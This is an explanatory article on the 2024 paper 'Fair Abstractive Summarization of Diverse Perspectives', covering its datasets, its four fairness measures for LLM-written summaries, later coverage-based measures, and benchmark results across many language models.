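# Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives: the 2024 paper by Kathleen McKeown and colleagues

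## The problem the paper took up, and the data it used

Large language models are often used to condense what many people have said, in reviews, tweets or debates, into a few sentences. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2024), a natural language processing paper by Yusen Zhang, Nan Zhang and ten colleagues, examines whether these summaries give some groups of speakers less space than they had in the original text. The researchers defined a summary as fair if it didn't underrepresent any group in this way. They devised four measures of fairness, tested nine models on six collections of text, and found that unfair summaries were common.

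Zhang and colleagues open with four Amazon reviews of a chair. Two reviewers liked it. One had bought it cheaply to start a home shop, and the other, a caregiver, found that it helped with grooming elderly people. The third complained that it made the whole room smell. The fourth wrote that it was neon orange instead of red, that the footrest was unstable and the quality poor, and that they lost money on shipping when they returned it. GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, summarised the reviews in four sentences. Two recommend the chair for home shops and praise its price and its usefulness to caregivers. The other two mention complaints about the smell and doubts about the quality. The summary leaves out the colour, the footrest and the return. They call it unfair because it covers more of what the satisfied customers wrote.

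The tilt is modest, though. Half the sentences are critical, and the favourable half takes up 28 of the 48 words. The unhappy customers' complaints mostly lost detail. How unfair the summary looks depends on whether one counts sentences, words or separate complaints, so McKeown and colleagues had to choose a way of counting before they could test anything.

### Extractive and abstractive summaries

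An extractive summarizer selects sentences or whole tweets from the source and copies them unchanged, while an abstractive summarizer writes new sentences, as GPT-3.5 did with the chair. Early research on fair summaries focused mostly on extractive programs, but people who ask a language model for a summary today nearly always get an abstractive one.

Fairness is easy to check in an extractive summary. Every sentence has an author whose group is on record, so a program can count the sentences from each group. Bagheri Nezhad, Bandyapadhyay and Agrawal (2024) used such a count in *Fair Summarization*. Their system prompts GPT-3.5 to pick equal numbers of tweets from two dialect groups, matches the output to the original tweets, counts those from each group, and tries again if the numbers differ. It needed an average of 1.6 repetitions over 75 summaries.

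Fairness is harder to measure in abstractive summaries because their content can't always be traced to a single source. For *Analyzing the Dialect Diversity in Multi-document Summaries*, a 2022 study of dialects on Twitter, Olabisi, Hudson and colleagues asked volunteers to summarize tweets about professional basketball in their own words. One volunteer wrote that some people thought the game was "awesome" and others thought it was "whack". That sentence doesn't come from any single tweet, so it has no author whose dialect could be looked up. Zhang and colleagues point out that even a single word in a summary can belong to more than one group, as "good" does when men and women both call a product good. Measuring fairness in abstractive summaries therefore requires estimating where the content came from, and the estimate can be wrong.

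### Earlier work on tweets

The first paper on the problem was *Fairness of Extractive Text Summarization* by Shandilya, Ghosh and Ghosh (2018), a two-page contribution to a web conference in Lyon. Later that year, Dash, Shandilya and colleagues published a much fuller study, *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, in which they ran eight extractive programs on three sets of tweets and had each program pick 50 tweets per set.

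One set of tweets was about Claritin, an allergy drug. Women had written 62 percent of them, and an earlier analysis had found that women reported serious side effects, such as heart palpitations and shortness of breath, that men did not mention. A summary that underrepresents women may therefore lose medical information as well as opinions. The programs erred in both directions. A proportional selection would have had 31 tweets by women and 19 by men, but LSA chose 35 and 15, and SumBasic chose 27 and 23.

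The disagreement was wider on tweets about the MeToo movement, 56 percent of which were by women. LexRank chose 34 tweets by women out of 50, and LSA chose 20. In a third set, on the 2016 US presidential election, SumBasic left out all the neutral tweets, which made up 7 percent of the total. Which group lost out depended a good deal on the program, and no group lost out every time.

Dash and colleagues compared the quality of the groups' tweets to address the objection that a summarizer should pick the best tweets, whoever wrote them. They found little difference. In the Claritin set, the men's tweets averaged 8.19 informative words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) and the women's 8.61. The study's annotators also reported that the groups mostly said different things, so leaving out one group's tweets changes what the reader learns.

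McKeown and colleagues thought different applications could call for different standards of fairness, and they did not settle on one. They considered equal representation, which gives every group the same share of the summary, and proportional representation, which matches each group's share of the summary to its share of the source. They also described a looser version of the proportional rule, borrowed from American employment regulation. It counts a group as underrepresented only if its selection rate is below 80 percent of the most favoured group's rate.

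Olabisi and colleagues extended the work from gender and politics to dialect with a dataset called DivSumm. It covers 25 topics with 90 tweets each, 30 for each of the dialects that a statistical model had classified as African-American, Hispanic and White English. Ten volunteers, who knew nothing about the dialect labels, produced extractive and abstractive summaries. In the extractive summaries, each dialect made up between 29.5 and 37.4 percent of the selected tweets on average, close to its one-third share of the source tweets.

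### Why the usual scores miss the problem

Researchers have traditionally graded a machine summary by comparing it with a reference summary that a person made from the same source. The best-known score, ROUGE, counts the words or word sequences that the two texts share. BERTScore, a newer one, uses a neural network to compare their meaning. Neither score uses information about who wrote the source texts, so a skewed summary can still score highly. In the MeToo results, for example, the neural program SummaRuNNer had the highest ROUGE scores, but women wrote 46 percent of the tweets it selected, ten percentage points below their share of the source tweets.

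Shandilya, Dash and colleagues, from the same circle of researchers, later tested the point directly in *Fairness for Whom?* (2021). They took 50 election tweets, split almost evenly among pro-Republican, pro-Democratic and neutral, and produced 15-tweet summaries with known slants. For reference summaries, they asked 15 left-leaning and 15 right-leaning workers to each choose the 15 tweets they thought most important. A summary with twelve pro-Republican tweets and no pro-Democratic ones scored about as well on ROUGE as a summary with six of each.

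The workers came in equal numbers from both camps, so an imbalance in the references is unlikely to explain this result. Averaging may be part of the explanation, because a one-sided summary's higher scores against references from its own camp can offset its lower scores against the others.

Six annotators also judged how fair the summaries were. ROUGE correlated moderately with the share of annotators who called a summary "very fair", at 0.51 to 0.64. These figures are rough because each correlation rests on only six to eight summaries. A measure that Shandilya and colleagues built from the opinions in the tweets correlated more strongly with the "very unfair" judgments, at 0.74 to 0.94.

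Their MeToo results are a bigger problem for this whole line of research. Readers' judgments of fairness followed the balance between the parties on the election tweets, but did not follow the balance between male and female authors at all on the MeToo tweets. The annotators had not been told the authors' gender, apparently could not guess it from the text, and judged by whether the various opinions appeared. A summary can therefore be fair to groups of writers and still seem unfair to readers, or the reverse. Zhang and colleagues count by groups of writers in several of their datasets, so the same problem applies to their work.

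Another objection to ROUGE is that the reference summary may itself be lopsided. If the person who wrote it favoured one side, a machine summary scores higher for favouring that side too. Zhang and colleagues raise this possibility, and they found that many of the human-written review summaries they examined failed their own standard. The DivSumm volunteers did much better, but they started from tweets split equally among three dialects. The published percentages are also averages over many summaries, since the five tweets in a single summary cannot divide evenly among three dialects.

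### The authors

The project was led from Penn State, where the first author, Yusen Zhang, and the last, Rui Zhang, worked. Their co-authors came from Yale, Salesforce Research, the University of Southern California, Columbia and Texas A&M. The team first posted the paper in November 2023 and presented it in Mexico City in June 2024 at NAACL, the North American conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

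Kathleen McKeown of Columbia is the eleventh of the twelve authors. She has worked on summarization since the field was small. She first submitted a proposal on the subject to the National Science Foundation in 1997, according to *A Linguist of Algorithms*, a university profile (Young, 2025). Her group's Newsblaster, a website that tracks the day's news and summarizes many articles at once, went live in 2001, according to the Columbia Data Science Institute. ACL (2025) named summarization among her fields when it gave her its Lifetime Achievement Award. The tenth author, Dragomir Radev of Yale, was her doctoral student in the 1990s and died in 2023.

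The subject also fits her other recent work. McKeown's CV (2025) lists an $80,000 Knight Foundation grant for 2024, which she led, on unbiased summaries of opinions from marginalized groups. She and her student Nicholas Deas later studied political texts in *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* (2025). The claims of the 2024 paper, however, belong jointly to all twelve authors.

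### PerspectiveSumm

To compare models, McKeown and colleagues needed source texts in which every passage carries a group label. They combined six existing datasets into PerspectiveSumm. Each dataset has a "social attribute", the property that sorts its texts into groups, and each value of the attribute is a group. Gender, for example, is an attribute with the values male and female. PerspectiveSumm contains 7,786 samples, each a bundle of text for a model to summarize.

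| Dataset | Material | Social attribute | Number of groups | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claritin | Tweets about an allergy drug | Gender | 2 | 1,350 |
| US Election | Tweets about the 2016 presidential race | Party | 3 | 1,350 |
| Yelp | Reviews of restaurants and other businesses | Sentiment | 3 | 1,500 |
| Amazon | Product reviews | Star rating | 5 | 1,500 |
| Supreme Court | Oral arguments before the US Supreme Court | Speaker | 3–10 | 665 |
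| Intelligence Squared | Public debates | Speaker | 2–10 | 1,421 |

The variety is useful because a weakness that shows up in tweets, reviews and court transcripts is unlikely to come from one odd dataset. But "group" means different things across the datasets. In the Claritin set a group is a demographic category, and in the transcripts it is one person. In the election set it is the tweet's stance, so a tweet counts as pro-Republican if it supports Donald Trump or attacks Hillary Clinton, whatever its author's party.

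Zhang and colleagues built their samples of tweets artificially. They drew tweets at random from each group in set ratios, varied the ratios and the number of tweets, and joined the results into one text. This lets them see how a model behaves as the share of men rises or falls, which would be harder with real threads, but they concede that the mixtures may not resemble what people encounter online. The Claritin collection that Dash and colleagues described has about 4,000 tweets. If the 1,350 samples come from that same pool, many tweets must appear in several samples, which makes the samples less independent than their number suggests.

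Gender has only two values in the data, a simplification that the authors acknowledge and say their method does not require. Dash and colleagues had already dropped the Claritin tweets whose author's gender was unknown.

The sentiment labels for the Yelp reviews are uncertain. The dataset did not include them, so McKeown and colleagues used NLTK, a standard software toolkit, to classify each review as positive, neutral or negative, and they note that it can misclassify. Such errors distort the record of what the source contained, so an accurate summary can look skewed.

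Each Yelp or Amazon sample consists of eight reviews, also chosen at random. The Amazon groups are the five star ratings, so each group averages fewer than two reviews and can easily contain only one customer. Only 32 of the Amazon products and 70 of the Yelp businesses have human-written reference summaries, which is a practical reason, besides the objections to ROUGE, to use measures that need no reference.

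McKeown and her colleagues cut the Supreme Court transcripts into segments that the models could take in, but a sample is still more than five times as long as an Amazon one on average. They kept whole transcripts only for Claude Instant, an Anthropic model that can take in 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They warn that cutting may damage the integrity of the dialogue. A lawyer's answer, for example, can end up in a different segment from the justice's question.

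In the debates, teams of two or three experts argue for or against a motion, and a moderator runs the event. Because the groups are the names of all participants, a moderator who introduces people and keeps time counts as a group to represent in the summary, just as each expert does. A reader of a debate summary would more likely want the two sides balanced. The authors mention that the transcripts carry more than one attribute and that people can see fairness differently in the same text, but their tests use the speaker as the unit.

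## How fairness is defined and measured

To decide whether a summary is fair, Zhang and colleagues compare each group's share of the source text with its share of the summary. They can easily calculate the share of the source, because every word in it has a group label, but they can only estimate the share of the summary.

### Estimating each group's share of the summary

A program first sorts the source text into blocks, one for each group. Zhang and colleagues published an example with their code that groups reviews of snack bags by star rating. One customer gave three stars and all the others gave five, so the program puts the three-star review in one block and the five-star reviews in another, and leaves the blocks for one, two and four stars empty. A group's share of the source is the fraction of the words that are in its block.

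Zhang and colleagues estimate each group's share of the summary in three ways. The simplest, N-gramScore, matches each word of the summary against the source blocks and credits it to every group that used it. It ignores word order and misses paraphrases, so "odour" in a summary is not credited to a customer who wrote "smell". Matching longer phrases would be stricter, but when the researchers tried sequences of two or three words, the summary and the source shared none in more than 80 percent of samples.

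The other two methods use neural networks to score how well the summary matches each block. BERTScore measures similarity of meaning, and BARTScore measures how likely a language model would be to produce the summary from the block. Neither score is a proportion, so Zhang and colleagues convert them with the softmax function, which gives group i the share

exp(sᵢ/T) / (exp(s₁/T) + … + exp(sᵣ/T))

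where s is a group's score, r is the number of groups and T is a setting called the temperature. (A language model's own temperature, which controls how it picks words, is a separate setting.) They use a temperature of 0.1, which magnifies small differences. If two groups' scores differ by 0.1, their estimated shares are 73 and 27 percent; at a temperature of 1 they would be 52.5 and 47.5 percent. Equal scores always produce equal shares, even if one group wrote most of the source.

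The estimates can differ widely. For example, 20 percent of GPT-4's summaries of Yelp reviews are unfair according to N-gramScore, compared with 61 percent according to BARTScore. The main results average the estimates from all three methods.

### Ratio fairness and equal fairness

Ratio fairness and equal fairness are two targets for the estimated shares. They are new names for the proportional and equal representation that Dash and colleagues had considered. If 70 percent of the source comes from one group and 30 percent from another, the target is a 70/30 summary under ratio fairness and a 50/50 summary under equal fairness.

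Zhang and colleagues use ratio fairness in their tests because they think a summary should compress the source but keep its proportions. They add in their ethics statement that this does not make ratio fairness more important, and their definition lets users set any target. The choice of target can change whether a summary counts as fair. For example, an evenly split summary of the 70/30 source is perfectly fair by the equal standard but underrepresents the majority by the ratio standard.

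Later researchers have used both equal and ratio fairness. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, study summaries of news from left, centre and right outlets, and take their ratio standard partly from the 2024 paper. They use a classifier rather than matching the summary to the source. For equal fairness, it labels each sentence of the summary as left, centre or right, and the score is the gap between the largest and smallest shares. For ratio fairness, they run it on the whole summary and compare its confidence in each label with the mix of source articles. This comparison is doubtful, because 90 percent confidence that a summary leans left does not mean that 90 percent of its content came from the left.

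### The four measures

In the table, p is a group's share of the source, q is its share of the summary, and r is the number of groups. The last column applies each measure to the same example, a source split 70/30 and a summary split 80/20.

| Measure | Formula for one summary | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Binary Unfair Rate (BUR) | 1 if q < τp for any group, otherwise 0; the tolerance τ is 0.8 | 1 |
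| Unfair Error Rate (UER) | (1/r) × Σ max(0, p − q) | 0.05 |
| Area Under Curve (AUC) | ∫ BUR dτ, for τ from 0 to 1 | 0.33 |
| Second-Order Fairness (SOF) | (1/r) × Σ \|shortfall − mean shortfall\| | 0.05 |

BUR classifies each summary as fair or unfair. The smaller group needs 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24 of the summary but gets 0.20, so the summary is unfair. Over a dataset, BUR is the percentage of summaries that are unfair.

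UER is the average shortfall across groups. Here the larger group has no shortfall and the smaller one has a shortfall of 0.10, so UER is 0.05.

AUC averages BUR over every possible tolerance, so nobody has to pick one. The smaller group's share of the summary is two thirds of its share of the source, so the summary fails at any tolerance above 0.67 and its AUC is 0.33. In practice, Zhang and colleagues sample ten tolerances, which would give 0.3 or 0.4 here, depending on where they lie.

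SOF measures how unevenly the shortfalls fall on the groups. The shortfalls of 0 and 0.10 each lie 0.05 from their mean.

### Where the 0.8 comes from

The tolerance comes from the "four-fifths rule" in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), which applies to employment selection rates by race, sex or ethnic group. Dash and colleagues had also used this rule.

BUR is more lenient than the hiring rule it is based on, because it compares a group only with its own share of the source, while the hiring rule compares it with the most favoured group. Suppose a summary of the 70/30 source is split 75/25. The smaller group has 83 percent of its source share, so the summary passes under BUR. The larger group has 107 percent of its source share, and 83 is only 78 percent of 107, so the summary fails the hiring rule.

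The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. If it also withdraws the four-fifths rule, its threshold will lose its legal basis, but BUR will work as before.

Zhang and colleagues recommend a tolerance of 0.8 or higher for sensitive topics such as party politics and a looser one for product reviews. They suggest a tolerance of 0 when each group only has to appear. Under their formula, however, a summary that omits a group would also pass, because a share of zero is not below zero. Any small positive tolerance would exclude such summaries, as Zhang and colleagues intend.

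### A puzzle in the SOF figures

With two groups, only one can be underrepresented in a summary, because any share it loses goes to the other. SOF must therefore equal UER for a single summary, as it does in the example. Yet on the Claritin tweets, which have two groups, Zhang and colleagues report a UER of 7.53 percentage points and an SOF of 0.17 percentage points for GPT-3.5.

According to a footnote in the first version of the paper, missing from the published one, Zhang and colleagues average each group's shortfall over the whole dataset before comparing the groups. The two figures imply average shortfalls of 7.70 points for one gender and 7.36 for the other. A low SOF therefore means that men and women have similar average shortfalls over many summaries, even if individual summaries are lopsided.

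One of the reported SOF values still looks wrong. When the researchers added a fairness instruction to the prompt, the unfairness rates were 7.28 for men and 7.08 for women. Their mean is 7.18, which matches the reported UER, but SOF should be half the gap between them, or 0.10, and the reported value is 0.98. A slipped decimal point would explain the difference. The error would matter because the researchers interpret the rise in SOF as a sign that the instruction biased the model towards one gender, whereas a value of 0.10 would mean that SOF fell.

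### Checking the estimates

Zhang and colleagues first tested their measures on fake summaries with a known balance. They took 100 Claritin samples and replaced each summary with five tweets from the source. In the biased version, men wrote all five tweets. In the balanced version, the tweets matched the source's gender proportions, so a sample with 20 percent male tweets got one tweet by a man and four by women. All three ways of estimating shares produced much higher BUR and UER for the biased sets. This test was easy, though, because the imbalance was extreme and the summaries were copied tweets, which a program can match to the source far more readily than a paraphrase.

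Four annotators with experience in summarization reviewed 20 samples from Claritin, 20 from Yelp and 10 from the debates. They broke each summary into separate facts and recorded which groups' texts supported each one. In a pilot round, their agreement was 0.69 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On Claritin, the shares estimated with BARTScore had a correlation of about 0.91 with the annotators' shares.

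The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the softmax temperature of 0.1 after finding that it fitted the annotations well, and they report no check on new examples. It also covers only BARTScore on one dataset, whereas most of their detailed analyses use N-gramScore.

The annotators also rated from 1 to 5 how well each summary represented each group. They were told to give the top rating only to groups whose share of the summary was at least 80 percent of their share of the source, which is the BUR threshold, so the ratings don't show whether readers would choose that threshold on their own.

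### Shared words and the number of groups

The fake summaries also exposed a weakness in N-gramScore, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. It gave the biased sets lower unfairness scores than the other methods did, because many words in the men's tweets also appeared in the women's.

Suppose a majority wrote 80 percent of the source. The summary has 20 words: 12 that both groups used, 7 that only the majority used and 1 that only the minority used. If each shared word counts once for each group, the majority is credited with 19 words and the minority with 13, or 59 and 41 percent. The majority needs 64 percent, so it is classed as underrepresented, even though it supplied seven of the eight words that only one group used.

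Counting the words in the same summary differently changes the result. If each shared word counts half for each group, as shared facts do in the paper's sample of the annotators' spreadsheet, the split is 65/35 and the summary is fair. If only the distinctive words count, the split is 87.5/12.5 and the minority is underrepresented.

Words shared between groups pull the estimate towards equal shares, and so does softmax when the scores are close. Both effects make summaries of unbalanced sources look less fair than they are. "Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives" reports more unfair summaries when the Claritin tweets were not evenly split between men and women, and some of that difference may come from these effects.

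The number of groups also affects the scores. Each additional group gives a summary another chance to fail BUR. If each group had an independent 20 percent chance of falling short, 36 percent of summaries would fail with two groups, 67 percent with five and 89 percent with ten. Real shares are not independent, since they add up to one, but the tendency is the same. UER moves in the opposite direction because it divides the total shortfall by the number of groups. A total shortfall of 0.10 gives a UER of 0.05 with two groups and 0.01 with ten. Scores for the court transcripts, which have up to ten speakers, are therefore not comparable with scores for the Claritin tweets.

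### The case against proportional shares

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, argue that proportional shares are the wrong target when many source texts repeat each other. This is the most direct criticism of the 2024 measures, and it came within about a year. Two of the four researchers, Yusen Zhang and Rui Zhang, were also first and last author on the original paper.

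Suppose six of eight equally long hotel reviews only praise the view, and the other two complain about slow service. A sensible summary would have one sentence on the view and one on the service. But the satisfied guests wrote 75 percent of the source, so they need at least 60 percent of the summary, and this one gives them 50 percent. To count as fair, the summary would have to spend more words on the view, even though the guests had nothing more to say about it.

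Li and colleagues propose Equal Coverage instead. It asks whether a sentence of the summary is equally likely to cover a document from any group. A sentence "covers" a document if the document supports what the sentence claims. The calculation has four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the summary into simple statements of one fact each, and a program removes near-duplicates.
2. The program cuts each document into chunks of up to 100 words.
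3. An entailment model, a neural network that judges whether one text follows from another, estimates the probability that each chunk supports each statement. The document gets the probability of its best chunk.
4. The program averages these probabilities over all statements, once for each group's documents and once for all documents together.

The Equal Coverage score is the average gap between the group figures and the overall figure, so lower is fairer:

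EC = (1/K) × Σ |overall coverage − coverage of group k|

where K is the number of groups. In the hotel example every review supports one of the two sentences. Coverage is one half for both groups, and the score is a perfect 0.

Equal Coverage has gaps too. A summary that no document supports also scores 0, because coverage is then zero for every group, so the score is only informative alongside a check on accuracy. It also doesn't measure whether a summary tells readers that satisfied guests outnumbered the others three to one. Li and colleagues note that language models can convey such proportions with words like "most" and "a few", but their formula doesn't check whether those words are accurate.

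Their other complaint is that averaging scores for single summaries can hide a constant tilt. Imagine one system that always leans towards negative reviews and another that leans equally far but in either direction, at random. Their average scores can be the same, yet only the first will consistently mislead shoppers. For this Li and colleagues designed Coverage Parity:

CP = (1/K) × Σ |average of (document's coverage − overall coverage) in group k|

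Coverage Parity averages over all of a group's documents in the whole dataset and takes the absolute value only afterwards. Biases in opposite directions cancel out, but a consistent bias remains, and its sign before the absolute value is taken shows which group benefits. A system can therefore score well on Coverage Parity even if many of its summaries are unbalanced, so the two measures should be used together. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, a 2025 paper on training models to write fairer summaries, uses both.

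SOF, as the 2024 team actually computed it, can also detect a constant bias, but it starts from proportional shares and so has the problem of repetition.

### Comparing the old and new measures

The choice of approach affects how fair a summary is rated. Li and colleagues calculated both Equal Coverage and proportional scores for summaries by four models on five datasets. Correlations between the two scores ranged from −0.14 to 0.32, and most were close to zero.

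To see which measure was better, they ran a small test with people. They used Amazon reviews, kept only sets with purely positive and negative reviews, and picked 25 GPT-3.5 summaries on which the two measures disagreed. Three paid annotators judged whether each summary leaned negative, leaned positive or was fair. Their verdicts matched Equal Coverage in 17 cases and the proportional measure, calculated with BARTScore, in 8.

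Li and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant under a resampling test. A two-sided sign test on 17 against 8 gives a p-value of about 0.11, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Using only cases where the two measures disagree is an efficient way to compare them, but it does not show how often either is right in general.

A more serious limitation is that the instructions defined fairness for the annotators. They were to work out what proportion of the distinct positive opinions and what proportion of the distinct negative opinions the summary mentioned, and to call it fair if the two were about equal. This definition is close to the idea behind Equal Coverage and far from proportional shares. The result shows that the program matches its designers' concept of fairness reasonably well, which is how Li and colleagues word their claim, but it is not evidence that people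 prefer that concept.

To test Coverage Parity, the researchers drew 5,000 resampled groups and checked which measure picked the same favoured side as the annotators. Coverage Parity did so in 95 percent of groups and SOF in 5 percent. Resampling adds no new judgments, so this wide gap still rests on a small number of summaries and the same instructions.

An exploratory test with language models did not clearly favor either score. Li and colleagues asked five models for an ordinary summary and then for a fair one, reasoning that the score closer to a model's implicit definition of fairness would improve more. Equal Coverage improved more in 12 of 25 combinations of model and dataset.

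The new measures also depend on the entailment model, and Li and colleagues had no suitable data for checking its accuracy on reviews or tweets. They repeated their calculations with three entailment models. On Amazon reviews, the Equal Coverage rankings of language models agreed closely, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.95. On one set of political tweets, however, the Coverage Parity rankings from two of the entailment models had a correlation of −0.13, so which language model ranks as fairest on those tweets depends on the entailment model used.

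## What tests of language models found

### The 2024 benchmark

Zhang and colleagues tested nine models from 2022 and 2023. Three were OpenAI's text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and three were different sizes of Meta's Llama 2. The others were Google's PaLM 2, Anthropic's Claude Instant and Alpaca, a small model built on the first Llama. For tweets and reviews, the researchers prompted each model to "write a short text containing the salient information" and did not mention fairness. The tweets and reviews came in random order without group labels, so any clues to which tweets were by women had to come from the text itself.

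The table shows BUR, the percentage of unfair summaries, averaged over the three ways of estimating shares. It omits Claude Instant because that model was tested separately.

| Dataset | Lowest of eight models | Highest of eight models | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claritin | 61.5 | 67.7 | 64.3 | 66.4 |
| US Election | 78.6 | 87.3 | 81.4 | 79.9 |
| Yelp | 36.2 | 45.7 | 38.6 | 39.4 |
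| Amazon | 73.5 | 84.4 | 75.9 | 74.8 |
| Supreme Court | 95.5 | 98.0 | 96.6 | 96.8 |
| Intelligence Squared | 84.4 | 91.1 | 84.5 | 87.7 |

On every dataset except Yelp, most summaries failed the fairness test. The differences between datasets are hard to interpret because the binary unfair rate (BUR), the share of summaries that fail, tends to rise with the number of groups.

Comparisons within a dataset are more useful, and they show little progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. GPT-4 had a lower rate on two of the six datasets and a higher one on four, and the gap was never more than about three points. A version of Llama 2 had the lowest rate on every dataset. The smallest did best on the election tweets and the debates, the middle one on Yelp, Amazon and the court transcripts, and the largest only on Claritin.

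GPT-3.5 had a low SOF on Claritin, meaning that its failures affected men and women about equally. Since the model had no information about who wrote each tweet, many of these failures may simply reflect how it selected content for the summary.

A few of the published numbers conflict. The introduction gives GPT-4's rate on Amazon as 74.27 percent, but the results table gives 74.78. The first figure is Alpaca's word-matching score, though the error makes no practical difference. A larger conflict is in the rate for Alpaca's Supreme Court summaries, which is 97.99 percent in the main table and 79.49 in the detailed one. The lower figure is the average of 70.77, 78.46 and 89.23 percent. These percentages match 46, 51 and 58 summaries out of 65, but no whole number of summaries out of the dataset's 665, so the lower figure probably covers only a small part of the data.

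The Yelp results for the largest Llama 2 also seem to contain an error. Its average shortfall (UER) of 2.81 points is the best in the table, but that average includes a BERTScore value of 0.03, while the other models' values range from 2.81 to 5.81. If the 0.03 is 3 percent entered as a fraction, the correct average is about 3.8, which is worse than the averages of both smaller versions of Llama 2.

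Claude Instant was the only model that summarized whole transcripts. By word matching, the only method that could handle texts this long, 99 percent of its court summaries and all of its debate summaries were unfair. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fairness is harder to maintain with long inputs, but their test can't establish this because no model summarized both the full transcripts and the short segments. A full transcript is also likely to include more speakers than a segment, which tends to raise BUR. Claude Instant's average shortfall was smaller than the other models' by the same method, at 1.8 points for the court and 2.4 for the debates, compared with 3.4 to 5.4.

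### Summaries written by people

The researchers also scored 100 human-written summaries of Amazon and Yelp reviews and compared them with GPT-3.5's. By word matching, 95 percent of the human summaries of Amazon reviews were unfair, compared with 68 percent of GPT-3.5's. For Yelp reviews, the figures were 68 and 21 percent. GPT-3.5's summaries were also fairer by BERTScore, but by smaller margins.

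Unlike the other two methods, BARTScore classed more of GPT-3.5's summaries as unfair than human ones, by 93 percent to 92 on Amazon and 64 percent to 56 on Yelp. The average shortfall on Yelp was still larger for the human summaries. The researchers' conclusion that people write less fair summaries than GPT-3.5 therefore depends mostly on the two methods they had not checked against annotators' judgments. By all three methods, human summaries often fail the proportional standard.

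One of the paper's examples shows how labelling errors can affect these scores. A person summarized eight reviews of a Mexican restaurant, praising the margaritas, chips, salsa and service but calling the rest of the food "average at best". Zhang and colleagues class the summary as unfair because it leaves out the only review labelled negative, by a customer who got pink beef on one visit and fell ill after another. But the sentiment program had labelled a second unhappy customer's review as positive, even though that customer complained of slow service and a "very soggy and tasteless" quesadilla. The summary's criticism of the food reflects that complaint, but can only be counted in the score as coverage of the positive reviews.

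The matching Amazon example contains a copying mistake. Below the reviews of a tank top, the paper prints a summary of tweets about Claritin.

### What the annotators found

The four annotators who helped check the estimates also assessed four of the models' summaries of 50 source texts. When they judged fairness by counting facts, text-davinci-003 had the lowest rate of unfair summaries on all three datasets, with 59 percent on Claritin, 15 percent on Yelp and 60 percent on the debates. When they rated how well each group was represented, GPT-3.5 did slightly better than the other models on Claritin and Yelp, but they rated every debate summary unfair.

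The two methods could give very different results for the same model. On Claritin, 82 percent of GPT-3.5's summaries were unfair by the count of facts, but only 45 percent were unfair by the ratings. This gap is odd, because both methods used the 80 percent threshold and the annotators could consult their counts when rating. The annotators agreed moderately on the ratings, with a kappa (a measure similar to Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.41.

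The annotations cover about 20 summaries per model on Claritin and Yelp and ten on the debates, so a single summary can shift a rate by five or ten percentage points. These samples are too small to rank the models, but they support the benchmark's broader findings, because under each method many summaries failed and GPT-4 was not the fairest model.

### Thirteen models and the coverage measures

Li and colleagues tested thirteen models from the GPT, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Claude families on reviews, tweets and news. They used 300 sets of documents from each of five datasets and asked for summaries of 50 or 100 words.

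No model was fairest on both coverage measures. Gemma 2 27B had the best overall score on Equal Coverage, which assesses single summaries, and Llama 2 70B had the best on Coverage Parity, which detects consistent bias across summaries. The abstract names Claude 3 Sonnet as the fairest model. It leads neither ranking, but the sum of its two overall scores is the lowest, and lower scores are fairer.

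Larger models were usually fairer than smaller ones from the same family, though GPT-4 did slightly worse than GPT-3.5 on Coverage Parity. But when Huang and colleagues tested thirteen open models on political news in 2026, medium-sized versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had the best balance of scores, rather than the largest ones.

On Amazon reviews, all thirteen models in the study by Li and colleagues favoured negative reviews most, unlike in the chair example, where GPT-3.5 gave more space to satisfied customers. The imbalance across the Amazon reviews was small. Coverage Parity ranged from 0.008 to 0.022, so a group's chance of coverage differed from the average by about one or two percentage points.

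*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) provides some support using a different method. It compared the framing of Amazon reviews with that of their summaries and found that the most common change was from positive to neutral. This change occurred in 6 to 7 percent of summaries by Llama models and GPT-3.5, and in 21 percent of those by Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model.

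Which way the summaries tilted also depended on which reviews were in the majority. When most reviews of a product were negative, GPT-3.5 covered the negative ones 4.0 points more than average and the positive ones 6.7 points less. When most were positive, five of the six models with published figures slightly favoured the positive ones, by 0.4 to 1.4 points. Li and colleagues had deliberately included equal numbers of review sets dominated by each sentiment. The overall tilt towards criticism partly reflects that choice, and summaries for a well-liked product might tilt slightly towards praise.

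The political results also differed between tweets and news. In tweets, all thirteen models favoured left-leaning authors. In news, ten favoured right-leaning articles, three favoured centrist ones, and all thirteen covered left-leaning articles least. The models also favoured tweets that supported a person or idea but news articles that opposed it. These differences are hard to explain by a fixed political preference in the models. The tilt in tweets was also only 0.3 to 0.7 points, compared with 0.3 for randomly chosen sentences.

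Huang and colleagues found a different pattern in news, where their models underrepresented the centre and overrepresented both partisan sides. Their study used different measures, articles and models from Li and colleagues' study, and it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

### The random baseline

Li and colleagues added a comparison that the 2024 benchmark lacked by scoring randomly chosen sentences from the source as if they were a summary. The table shows Equal Coverage scores, and lower scores mean fairer summaries.

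| Material | Random sentences | Thirteen models |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 0.062 | 0.068–0.088 |
| Tweets, by ideology | 0.028 | 0.043–0.048 |
| News, by ideology | 0.078 | 0.078–0.127 |
| Tweets, for or against a target | 0.013 | 0.025–0.034 |
| News, for or against a target | 0.018 | 0.112–0.142 |

The random sentences were at least as fair as every model on all five datasets, but this doesn't make them better summaries. A sentence copied from one review will often match only that review, so coverage is low for every group and the gaps between groups are small. If a model writes that most customers liked the fit, that sentence can cover six reviews and miss two, so the gap can be larger. Part of the models' disadvantage may therefore come from combining reviews, as a summary should.

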